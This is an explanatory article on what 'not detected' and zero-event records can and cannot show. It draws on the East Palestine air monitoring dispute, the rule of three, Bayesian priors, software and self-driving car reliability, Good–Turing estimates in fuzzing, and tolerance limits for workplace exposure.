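The result at 50 ppb was unclear because the positive control was faulty. The cylinders of test gas also contained ethanol, and the detectors respond to many chemicals, so a reading did not prove that they had detected butyl acrylate. Goodman reports that the tests confirmed the detectors could not reliably detect butyl acrylate at 50 ppb. The earlier trial supports that conclusion, but the May assessment did not settle the question.

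The faulty gas may also have caused some of the inaccuracy at low concentrations. Even so, a method that is accurate only at 1,000 ppb and above would meet the hygienists' rule only for exposure limits above 10,000 ppb. The detectors did better with vinyl chloride, since the more sensitive models responded to it at 50 ppb.

The task force finished its measurements in six days. A simpler trial with one detector and a reliable supply of 50 ppb gas could have revealed the problem before technicians entered the first home.

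### The EPA's reply

One of the EPA's three arguments in its defence was that it had other equipment. In *Is the air monitoring equipment detecting chemicals of concern?*, the agency acknowledged that some devices might miss low levels of butyl acrylate, but said that independent tools in use at the same time could detect it below harmful levels. These included a mobile laboratory and metal canisters that collected air for later analysis.

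This is good evidence about outdoor air, but much weaker evidence about the air in homes. According to Goodman, further indoor sampling in about 100 homes tested only for vinyl chloride and hydrogen chloride, and found neither. Chemicals could also reach indoor air without first spreading through the village. Coelho, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2024), in *Environmental and private property contamination following the Norfolk Southern chemical spill*, found that some chemicals had entered buildings from a contaminated creek underneath them.

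The EPA also argued that the detectors were suitable for their purpose. Mark Durno, who coordinated its response, told the Allegheny Front (*Scientist questions EPA's handling of East Palestine cleanup*) that the agency used them to find "acute levels", high enough to cause short-term or even life-threatening illness. In The Vindicator's *EPA defends air monitoring equipment*, he conceded that they were "not the best equipment" but called them adequate. According to the EPA's *About Air Monitoring*, most versions could detect 0.2 ppm (200 ppb). That is ten times the level for longer exposure, so it supports Durno's claim about emergencies but does not address the criticism in the draft.

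The third argument was that people could smell butyl acrylate at very low concentrations. Durno said that at 20 ppb the odour would drive people out within minutes. There is some support for this from one building, which Coelho and colleagues report that CTEH's team left within 10 minutes because of "overwhelming odors", while their data sheet recorded less than 0.1 ppm. The business owner's laboratory test found 26 ppb of butyl acrylate. The smell was a better warning than the detector there, although other chemicals may have contributed to it.

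Smell is still hard to use as a measuring instrument. Unified Command's assessment cites odour thresholds from 0.29 to 101 ppb, with recent research favouring the lower end. People also get used to smells, and Goodman found no sign that residents knew the screening relied on odour. The EPA had told them that a smell was not necessarily cause for alarm. Nobody appears to have given the technicians a positive control, such as a known 20 ppb sample to smell.

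### The dispute over the safe level

Whether the detectors were adequate depends on which safe level is right. Paul Nony, CTEH's principal toxicologist, told E&E News that people exposed to 330 ppb of butyl acrylate should smell it but would not be expected to feel irritation. He said the 20 and 50 ppb levels were based only on odour and had "no relationship to health effects".

Government health experts disagreed. ATSDR said it had reviewed the scientific literature exhaustively, and an EPA official told Goodman that the agency's scientists had lowered the level because of the risk of allergic reactions. Pennsylvania's health department said symptoms could begin at around 50 ppb. The department told E&E News that the 20 ppb level was meant for exposures lasting hours, but its own draft described it as a limit for exposures of up to a year.

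In Nony's view, the negative results were useful because a detector that responds at 160 or 200 ppb can usually identify air above 330 ppb, but ATSDR's view was that they could not show a home was safe. More than 90 percent of the 702 people who answered a government survey reported headaches, but this does not show which view is right because the survey did not measure what they had breathed.

### Values below the reporting limit

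Reporting limits caused a separate dispute about soil and creek sediment. AP's analysis, *EPA data make it hard to know the extent of the contamination*, examined 8,758 test results published by the EPA. About 6,400 (73 percent) gave no amount because the chemical was below the reporting limit. Norfolk Southern's contractors published values even below that limit, and nearly 95 percent of their 26,874 results from 2023 showed detectable amounts.

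The two sets of results cover different samples, so their differences do not prove that the EPA hid widespread contamination. A detectable amount may also be harmless. The screening level was usually higher than the reporting limit. When it was, leaving out values below the reporting limit could not hide a single chemical above its screening level.

Leaving out values below the reporting limit matters more for mixtures. Suppose a soil sample contains five chemicals with similar effects, each at 30 percent of its safe level and just below its reporting limit. The report would list all five as "not detected", although together they would reach 1.5 times the safe level if their effects added up. Laboratories can avoid this by reporting the values they have and marking the less accurate ones as estimates.

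A former CTEH scientist has made the more serious allegation that managers pressured staff to report "zeros". IBTimes UK's *Whistleblower Complaints Trigger Federal Probe Into Alleged US EPA Cover-Up* describes the complaint, which remains unproven. In October 2026 the EPA's inspector general announced a review of the response. Scripps News' *EPA response to 2023 Ohio train derailment will be investigated* reports that the review will examine whether the agency had "sufficient data" for its public assurances.

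### What independent researchers found later

In September 2023, researchers from the University of Kentucky and Wayne State University hung charcoal badges in 15 buildings where monitors had shown consistently high levels of volatile chemicals. Goodman reports that they found traces of butyl acrylate in three of them, but too little to measure confidently. The researchers thought the traces were highly unlikely to have come from the derailment, because the chemical breaks down quickly and is common in household products.

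The researchers found no butyl acrylate at any of 18 locations in April 2024. University of Kentucky's *Indoor Air Sampling Results* (2024), a sample letter to participants, does not state the detection limit, but it reports another chemical at 0.1 micrograms per cubic metre. The safe level of butyl acrylate, 20 ppb, is about 105 micrograms per cubic metre. The method could therefore be 100 times less sensitive to butyl acrylate than to the other chemical and still detect it below a tenth of the safe level.

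Both studies are reassuring about the air at the time of sampling, but neither can show what residents breathed in February 2023. A University of Pittsburgh team has also tested air and water in 100 homes, but its findings were not yet available in early 2026, according to Allegheny Front's *Research projects look at health of humans and dogs in East Palestine* (2026).

CBS News' *Vinyl chloride exposure detected in 74% of urine samples* reports that urine samples taken five months after the derailment showed signs of vinyl chloride exposure in 14 of 19 people living within a mile of the site, compared with 5 percent in national samples. Only one of the 19 had signs of butyl acrylate exposure. The others may still have been exposed to it in February, since a test five months later could easily miss a chemical that had already left the body.

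### A check for any report

A reader can check a negative result in five steps:

1. **Method.** Find out which instrument or laboratory method the investigator used, and whether it measures the substance in question.
2. **Limit.** Find the quantification limit for that substance. If the report gives only a detection limit, multiplying it by three gives a rough estimate.
3. **Safe level.** Find one for the same substance, length of exposure and people, and convert it to the same units as the limit.
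4. **Ratio.** Divide the limit by the safe level.
5. **Verdict.** If the ratio is below 0.1, the method is sensitive enough. If the detection limit itself is above the safe level, a negative result cannot show that the exposure is safe. In between, a negative result suggests that the level was below the safe one when the investigator measured it, but leaves little margin.

The table applies the check to results from West Virginia and East Palestine. For the detectors and badges, it uses the detection limit because no clear quantification limit is available, so their ratios are too favourable.

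| Test | Limit | Safe level | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCHM in tap water | 10 ppb | 120 ppb | 0.08 | Sensitive enough |
| Butyl acrylate, handheld detector | 160 ppb | 330 ppb | 0.48 | Little margin |
| Butyl acrylate, handheld detector | 160 ppb | 50 ppb | 3.2 | Cannot show safety |
| Butyl acrylate, handheld detector | 160 ppb | 20 ppb | 8 | Cannot show safety |
| Butyl acrylate, the EPA's outdoor badges | 9 ppb | 20 ppb | 0.45 | Little margin |
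| Butyl acrylate, 18 locations in 2024 | Not stated | 20 ppb | Unknown | Ask the laboratory |

East Palestine residents could not easily have made this check in 2023. Joseph found that, as of that August, the EPA's website gave raw air sampling data without the screening levels or any indication of whether results exceeded them. If a report omits the detection limit or the safe level, the reader should ask for the missing number before relying on "not detected".

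## Counting trials in which nothing went wrong

In East Palestine, technicians compared a measured concentration with a safe level. Often an investigator has only a count. For example, 300 patients took a drug and none had a severe reaction, or a fleet of cars drove a million miles without a death. Seeing no harm in *n* trials puts an upper bound on the rate of harm, but does not show that the rate is zero. The upper bound is the highest rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence.

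### The rule of three

Suppose every patient who takes a drug has the same probability *p* of a severe reaction. One patient escapes it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* patients all escape it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

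Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised the rule of three among doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* When no patient has a reaction, the rule sets the 95 percent upper bound on the reaction rate at about 3 divided by the number of patients. For 300 patients, that is 1 percent. If the true rate were higher, the chance of at least one reaction among the 300 would be more than 95 percent.

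| Trials without harm | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |

The top row applies to the workshop's six air samples, none of which exceeded the legal limit. Based on that count alone, the air could be over the limit on as many as 39 percent of shifts. The count doesn't include how far below the limit each reading was, which the consultant also knows.

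The 3 is for 95 percent confidence. It becomes 2.3 for 90 percent and 4.6 for 99 percent. If one harm does occur in *n* trials, the 95 percent bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ *n*.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series included a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds still ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series. The bound of 12 in 100 was high because the surgeons had reported only about 25 operations, not because they were more dangerous than the others. One report had called keyhole surgery "the method of choice" for removing an appendix. Eypasch and colleagues thought such statements premature or even irresponsible when they rest on a single series.

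### How a clean record can mislead

The derivation assumes that someone notices every harm. If the probability of noticing a harm is *d*, the chance that a trial produces a recorded harm is *pd*, and the bound becomes 3 ÷ (*nd*). If doctors recognise only half of severe reactions, 300 records with no reaction give the same bound as 150 would with perfect detection, which is 2 percent instead of 1.

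Underreporting on this scale is common. According to Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, the US road safety regulator estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. If we counted injury crashes from police records, *d* would be 0.68 and the bound would be about 1.5 times as high.

A delay before harm appears can reduce *d* to zero, as it did in the early months of the BSE epidemic. If doctors follow 300 patients for six months and find no harm, the records give no upper bound on the risk of a cancer that takes ten years to appear, though they may give a good one for allergic reactions, which appear within hours.

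The trials must also be independent, and they are not if a single cause, such as a contaminated batch of heparin, could harm many patients at once. A hospital that treated its 300 patients from ten batches has tested only ten batches, so the upper bound on the share of bad batches is about 26 percent, even if every bad batch would have caused harm that the hospital noticed.

A bound applies only to people and conditions like those in the trials. Surgeons may try a new operation on their healthiest patients first, and less experienced surgeons may adopt it later. For software, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody could convert a failure rate from one environment to another.

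Selective publication can also make the count misleading. Suppose 20 hospitals each try a procedure on 100 patients, and each patient has a 3 percent chance of a serious complication. Each hospital has about a 5 percent chance of seeing no complications, so on average one of the 20 will see none. If only that hospital publishes, readers will calculate an upper bound of 3 percent from a result that was due to luck. They would do better to ask for the results of all 20.

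### Starting from what is already known

The rule of three uses only the count, although doctors usually know something about a new drug before they try it. Bayesian analysts express that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible reaction rates, and then update it with the data. For counts, they often use a beta distribution as the prior. It has two numbers, *a* and *b*, and works like having already seen *a* reactions among *a* + *b* patients. After *n* more patients without a reaction, *a* stays the same and *b* grows by *n*. The average rate is then *a* ÷ (*a* + *b* + *n*), which is also the probability that the next patient has a reaction.

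An analyst who wants to appear neutral may choose a flat prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally probable (*a* and *b* are both 1). The 95 percent bound is then about 3 ÷ (*n* + 1), almost the same as the rule of three. But Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that other supposedly neutral priors give very different answers when the count is zero. They also object that these priors are unrealistic because they put half of the probability on rates above 50 percent. For a new drug, that would mean an even chance that it causes a severe reaction in most patients.

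Their example, taken from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, is a dye that radiologists inject to make organs visible on a scan. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors have given a new dye to 167 patients, with no reactions. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the new dye's risk of 1.8 percent, or 180 in 10,000, which is twelve times the known risk of the old dye.

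Winkler and colleagues instead assume that the new dye is probably similar to the old one. They set the prior average at 15 in 10,000, with a 95 percent chance that the rate is below 75 in 10,000. The beta distribution that fits these two judgments has *a* = 0.042 and *b* = 27.96. After the 167 patients, the average falls to 2.2 in 10,000 and the 95 percent bound falls to 11 in 10,000.

These figures look too optimistic. If the new dye were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78 percent chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients, so the data hardly distinguish the old rate from a much lower one. Most of the optimism comes from the fitted prior, which gives about an 80 percent chance, before anyone has tried the new dye, that its risk is below 1 in 10,000, one-fifteenth of the old dye's. A doctor could accept both of the stated judgments without believing that. Winkler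 and colleagues tried priors of many different strengths with the same average, and the 95 percent bound never exceeded 40 in 10,000. But that average rests on the resemblance between the two dyes, which can barely be tested with 167 patients.

### When a cautious number leads to an incautious decision

Winkler and colleagues make a stronger case with a story about one of their own families. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders. She was the first baby to do so, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her parents needed to know how likely she was to have the disorder, which affects about 1 baby in 250,000. The answer depends on how often the test comes back positive for a healthy baby:

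- With the observed rate of false positives, which was zero, Casey would certainly have the disorder.
- With the rule of three, the rate is at most 3 in 13,000, which gives less than a 2 percent chance that she has it.
- With a prior based on experts' knowledge of the test, the average rate is 1 in 14,000, which gives a 5.3 percent chance.

Using the upper bound on the test's false-positive rate understated the danger to Casey about threefold, because the more often a test wrongly flags healthy babies, the less worrying a positive result is. A bound that is cautious about the test's accuracy can therefore understate the risk to a baby who tests positive. Winkler and colleagues recommend reporting the whole range of possible rates instead, and leaving any caution to the decision itself.

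Adding upper bounds together is also misleading. Suppose a machine has five parts, any of which can stop it, and each part has passed 100 tests. The upper bound for each part is 3 percent, and the five bounds add up to 15 percent. But if the chance of at least one failure among the five parts were 15 percent, 100 clean tests of every part would be almost impossible. Taken together, the same tests put that chance below 3 percent.

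Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, give this compounding pessimism as one reason to prefer a single best estimate. They suggest estimating the risk as 2 ÷ (5*n*) when *n* trials have produced no harm, and using the observed rate otherwise. The formula approximates an estimate that minimizes the largest expected error. A hospital can use it to compare a procedure that has caused no recorded harm with one that has.

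For the 167 patients, the methods give answers that range from 0 to 180:

| Method | Serious reactions per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0 |
| Prior of Winkler and colleagues, average | 2.2 |
| Prior of Winkler and colleagues, 95% bound | 11 |
| Quigley and colleagues | 24 |
| Flat prior, average | 59 |
| Rule of three | 180 |

The Strathclyde formula is a reasonable way to fill in a missing number, but Quigley and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion from it. In one of their examples, 1 percent of sepsis deaths nationally were avoidable. A hospital changed its procedures and then had no avoidable deaths among 50 patients. The formula gives 0.8 percent, and they conclude that the change reduced the risk. But even if the change had no effect, the hospital had a 61 percent chance of seeing no avoidable deaths. The formula gives a figure below 1 percent whenever there are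 no avoidable deaths among more than 40 patients, so a hospital with 41 patients that changed nothing would have about a two-in-three chance of appearing to improve.

The upper bound suits an investigator who wants to know how high the risk could be. For choosing between two drugs or procedures, an average based on a stated prior is better, provided that other reasonable priors lead to the same choice. With the dye they may not, so a larger trial is needed. If about 2,000 patients had no reaction, the rule-of-three bound would fall to the old dye's risk.

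### Software that must almost never fail

The bound falls only in proportion to the number of trials, so showing that a failure rate is very low takes a very long test. To take an extreme case, makers of civil aircraft have to keep catastrophic failures of critical systems below one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

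There is a reason for such a strict requirement. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But it is hard to show that a system meets the requirement. They calculate that if a program has run for some period without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has an even chance of running for at least as long again. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it therefore has a 50 percent chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and only a 10 percent chance of surviving the next 9,000.

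Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, independently reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy that just met this standard would run for 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

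Engineers usually fix the faults they find, but they can't assume that reliability will keep improving at the same rate, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a military-style command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Each repair can also introduce a new fault. To be confident that it has not, the engineers must again run the program for a long time without a failure.

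Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs, a rate engineers can measure in a reasonable time. If the failures are independent, at least two versions will fail together only about 3 times in a trillion runs, or about once in 100 million hours at one run per second.

The calculation depends on the versions failing independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Different programmers make similar mistakes even if their teams never talk to one another, and some inputs are hard for every version. Testing is also a poor way to detect joint failures that are very rare. If two versions failed together once in 10 million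 hours, engineers could run them for 100 years and most likely never see it happen. They might then wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently.

Some systems are easier to test because they rarely have to act. A reactor's emergency shutdown system may receive a demand only a few times a year, so a test rig can run through centuries of demands in days. Butler and Finelli calculate that for a system that receives one input a day and can process it in a tenth of a second, the test of more than a million years would shrink to 1.3 years. They add that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, so the test would shrink by less in practice.

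Faster computers have since made such simulated testing much cheaper. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulation resembles real use and whether the program that checks the answers can recognise a wrong one. In the workshop formula, more simulated runs raise *n* but leave coverage unchanged. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set any fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can afford.

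Other evidence, such as a good record with similar products, can help, but it has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If a company has delivered ten successful systems and nothing else is known about its methods, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one succeeds at 11 in 12. Those odds are encouraging for an ordinary product but far too low for an aircraft.

### Driving hundreds of millions of miles

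Self-driving cars offer a test of these arguments because engineers have now collected part of the evidence that once seemed out of reach. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Dividing 3 by this rate shows that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

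That figure assumes a perfect record. To estimate a similar death rate to within 20 percent, the cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years and involve 96 deaths. At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before sale and would need other methods.

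Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026. The total had reached 271 million by September, according to the Electrek headline linked in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That total is almost exactly RAND's distance, but the miles were not free of deaths. The news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them.

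Waymo's car may have done nothing wrong in that crash, but a fair comparison has to count the death because the human death rate also includes people who die through someone else's fault. With one death, the required distance rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

It has driven far enough to draw them about less rare harms. Across all its cities, Waymo reports 94 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, about 3 instead of 50. In three of the cities it had none. The table applies the rule of three to those three:

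| City | Miles driven (millions) | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Chance of no such crash at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.04% |
| Austin | 15.8 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 7% |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 29% |

Waymo's website lists a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Atlanta and Austin, but the strength of the evidence differs greatly among them. The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that the cars are in fewer serious crashes than human drivers are. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about 1.2 such crashes over the same distance (Waymo, 2026), so having none there would be unsurprising even if the cars were no safer. The Austin record falls just short of the usual standard of evidence.

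These are the company's own figures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, separately studied about 50 million driverless miles. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police, and 81 percent fewer with injuries. In Austin, their overall crash rate was 4 percent higher than human drivers', though the sample was small.

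The hardest part of the study was deciding what counts as a crash. Companies must report even trivial bumps, which ordinary drivers often don't report. The institute's researchers read through 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of them. Counting them all would have made the cars look several times more dangerous. Waymo's comparison is also limited because it leaves out motorways, where the company had driven relatively little. In May 2026, Waymo paused its motorway service in several cities to fix how its cars handle roadworks.

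Kalra and Paddock were right about testing before release. Most of the evidence came from trips with paying passengers, after regulators and the company had accepted the risk on other grounds. The evidence also covers many versions of the software, which Waymo pools because splitting the miles by version would leave too few for a useful comparison. The total is therefore weaker evidence about the newest version than its size suggests.

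### Kinds of harm that nobody has seen yet

The rule of three applies to a harm that someone has defined in advance, such as a death or a severe reaction. An investigator may also want to know how likely the next trial is to produce a kind of harm that nobody has recorded. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this while breaking codes during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is:

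chance of a new kind on the next trial ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of trials

Suppose doctors give a drug to 200 patients and record each patient's main complaint. 150 have none, 24 have headaches, 12 have nausea and 8 have a rash. The remaining six each have a complaint that no other patient shares, such as ringing in the ears. The chance that the next patient has a complaint not yet on the list is about 6 ÷ 200, or 3 percent.

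If we shuffle the 200 records and turn them over one at a time, the last one will show a complaint not found in the other 199 only if it belongs to one of the six patients with a unique complaint. The chance of that is 6 in 200. The next patient is in nearly the same position as that last record, so the chance of a new complaint is about the same. Like the rule of three, this estimate assumes that the next patient comes from the same population as the others. It is also rough, because with only six unique complaints the true chance could easily be 1 or 5 percent.

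The estimate can distinguish between two records that otherwise look alike. If the 50 patients with complaints had all reported headaches, nausea or a rash, the doctors would have reason to think their list was nearly complete. Six complaints reported by only one patient each suggest that more kinds will appear.

However, if no complaint appears exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, which understates the true chance. A side effect that strikes 1 percent of patients has a 13 percent chance of appearing in none of the 200. If nobody in the trial has any complaint, the estimate is again zero, but under the rule of three the rate of complaints of any kind could still be as high as 1.5 percent. An investigator should use the rule of three in that case.

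The estimate also depends on how people sort what they see. Doctors who wrote "pain in the left knee" and "pain in the right knee" separately would record more unique complaints than colleagues who wrote "joint pain", and would get a higher estimate from the same patients. Doctors should choose the categories before looking at the results.

The estimate also doesn't measure how serious a new kind of harm would be. The 3 percent could all be dry mouth and hiccups, or it could include liver failure. A low estimate is not very reassuring if the rare harms are dangerous, and an investigator has to judge their severity from other evidence, such as what the drug does to cells or animals.

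### Counting new behaviour in software

Marcel Böhme brought this method to software testing in *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018). Security researchers often use a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes. If a week of fuzzing causes no crashes, they have to decide whether to stop. Böhme compared these researchers to ecologists who sample a forest and want to know how many species they have missed.

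In the simplest version, each input is a trial and each path through the program's code is a species. Suppose the fuzzer has tried 10 million inputs and 500 paths have appeared exactly once. By the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 1 in 20,000. If the researchers also count a first crash as a new species, the chance that the next input causes a crash cannot be higher than the chance that it reveals a new species. The estimate is therefore an approximate upper limit on the remaining risk, even if no input has yet caused a crash.

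This estimate improves on the rule of three in one respect, because the researchers learn from harmless behaviour as well as from failures. It can give a higher number, though. For 10 million clean inputs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10 million on the crash rate, far below 1 in 20,000. But the researchers can tell from the many paths seen only once that large parts of the program remain unexplored, which they could not learn from a count of crashes.

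Many modern fuzzers break the assumption that every trial is alike. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and generates variations of it, so the inputs change as the test goes on. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz showed in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the ordinary estimators then substantially underestimate the remaining risk. An engineer who relied on them might stop after a small fraction of the testing needed to reach the intended level of risk. The paper proposes corrected estimators for this case.

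No correction can account for inputs that the fuzzer cannot produce. If part of a program runs only after a user enters a valid password, and the fuzzer never generates one, the estimate can fall towards zero while all of that code remains untested. Someone who tests an AI model with only one style of prompt has the same problem.

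## Measuring an exposure that varies from day to day

The rule of three uses only the number of readings, but the workshop's consultant can also use the values of the six readings to estimate how high exposure gets on the worst days. That estimate depends on how exposures usually vary.

### Why a few days are much worse than the rest

Workplace exposure varies even when everyone tries to keep conditions constant. *Testing Compliance with Occupational Exposure Limits for Airborne Substances* (2011), guidance from the British Occupational Hygiene Society and its Dutch counterpart, reports that most results usually fall within a fairly narrow range, but a few are four or five times the median or even higher, for no clear reason.

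This pattern arises because the effects of different causes of exposure tend to multiply together. Suppose that the pace of work, the ventilation and the worker's distance from the oven each independently either double or halve the exposure on a given day, with equal probability. All three double it on one day in eight, when the worker breathes eight times the baseline amount, and all three halve it on another day in eight, when the worker breathes an eighth of the baseline. The average is almost twice the baseline, because the bad days raise it much more than the good days lower it.

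When many causes multiply in this way, exposures follow a lognormal distribution, so their logarithms follow a bell curve. Hewett, in *Industrial Hygiene Exposure Assessment*, advises hygienists to assume this distribution unless they have a compelling reason not to. Two numbers describe the distribution. The geometric mean is the median exposure, and the geometric standard deviation (GSD) measures the spread as a ratio. If the GSD is 2.5, exposure is more than 2.5 times the median on about one shift in six. Hewett classes a GSD of up to 1.5 as low variability and anything above 2.5 as high. According to BOHS, 2.5 is close to the middle of the range for groups of workers who share a workplace and a job title.

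### Why the mean is not enough

Legal limits usually apply to every worker on every shift, so a low average does not show that an employer complies. Hygienists therefore look at the 95th percentile, the exposure that 95 percent of shifts stay below:

95th percentile = geometric mean × GSD^1.645

With a geometric standard deviation (GSD) of 2.5, the 95th percentile is about 4.5 times the median and 3 times the mean. A workplace with this GSD and a mean exposure of half the limit would exceed the limit on about 11 percent of shifts.

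No set of measurements can show that exposure will never exceed the limit, because a lognormal distribution has no upper bound. BOHS therefore treats an employer as complying if fewer than 5 percent of exposures are above the limit, while noting that the law allows none.

The mean is more relevant when harm depends on the total dose over many years. For contaminated sites, EPA guidance uses an upper confidence limit on the mean and warns against confusing it with the 95th percentile. A "95 percent upper limit" in a report could mean either. The mean can be well below an exposure limit that many individual shifts exceed.

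### Twenty-six measurements and seven

BOHS illustrates the problem with 26 measurements of dust in the weaving sheds of a cotton mill. Its working group fitted a lognormal curve to all 26, then to seven of them chosen at random. The table gives the results in milligrams per cubic metre:

| | 26 measurements | 7 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated mean | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Confidence range for the mean | 0.52–0.79 | 0.40–1.77 |
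| Estimated 95th percentile | 1.38 | 1.77 |
| Upper limit on the 95th percentile (95% confidence) | 1.98 | 6.9 |

The seven measurements gave almost the same mean as the full set but very little information about the worst days. The working group assumed, for illustration, a legal limit of 1.7. Based on the seven measurements, the 95th percentile could be four times that limit. Only one of the 26 measurements in the full set exceeded the limit, but even the full set would not show compliance with 95 percent confidence, because its upper confidence bound of 1.98 is above 1.7.

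With few samples, an investigator can easily miss the days of high exposure. If exposure exceeded the limit on a quarter of all shifts, three random samples would all be below it 42 percent of the time, and six would all be below it 18 percent of the time. Hewett criticises a 1977 procedure from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health on these grounds, because it allowed hygienists to reach a decision after one or a few readings below half the limit. If exposures had a geometric standard deviation of 2.5 and exceeded the limit on a quarter of shifts, a single reading would be below half the limit 47 percent of the time.

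Employers also have an incentive to stop early. As BOHS points out, someone with two low readings can only lose by taking a third.

### The upper tolerance limit

The upper limit in the last row of the table is an upper tolerance limit. It is a level that, with a stated confidence, at least 95 percent of exposures stay below. The formula resembles the one for the 95th percentile, but replaces 1.645 with a larger multiplier, *K*, to allow for the small number of samples:

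upper tolerance limit = geometric mean × GSD^*K*

Suppose that six samples from a workplace contain 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30 and 0.45 mg/m³ of dust, and that the legal limit is 1 (these numbers are invented). The calculation has four steps:

1. **Find the geometric mean.** The natural logarithms of the six readings average −1.677, which corresponds to 0.187 mg/m³.
2. **Find the spread.** The standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.630, which corresponds to a GSD of 1.88.
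3. **Estimate the 95th percentile.** This is 0.187 × 1.88^1.645, or about 0.53.
4. **Calculate the upper tolerance limit.** For six samples, *K* is 2.187 at 70 percent confidence and 3.708 at 95 percent. The upper tolerance limits are about 0.74 and 1.9.

The six samples give a little over 80 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of shifts exceed the limit, so they pass a standard that requires 70 percent confidence and fail one that requires 95 percent.

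The choice between the two standards is again a choice between false reassurance and false alarms. The next table shows how often six random samples would pass, assuming that exposures are lognormal:

| True share of shifts above the limit | Passes at 70% confidence | Passes at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 77% | 25% |
| 5% | 30% | 5% |
| 10% | 15% | 2% |

The stricter standard rarely passes a bad workplace, but with six samples it also fails three-quarters of workplaces that exceed the limit on only one shift in 250. Hewett thinks less confidence is acceptable if hygienists will soon measure again. He recommends high confidence if the substance is particularly toxic or the legal limit is out of date.

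More samples reduce both errors. The multiplier for 95 percent confidence is 7.655 for three samples, 2.911 for ten and 2.396 for twenty, according to *Tolerance Factor (K)*, an official table from Illinois. With the same geometric mean and GSD from 14 samples, the workplace in the example would have passed at 95 percent confidence. An investigator who only counted samples above the limit would need 59 samples, none of them above it, to reach the same conclusion.

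Needing only 14 samples instead of 59 depends on assuming that exposures are lognormally distributed. Hewett recommends plotting the readings and running a formal test of fit, although six readings can reveal only the worst departures from a lognormal distribution. If the fit is poor, the hygienist may have combined two groups with different exposures, such as indoor and outdoor workers.

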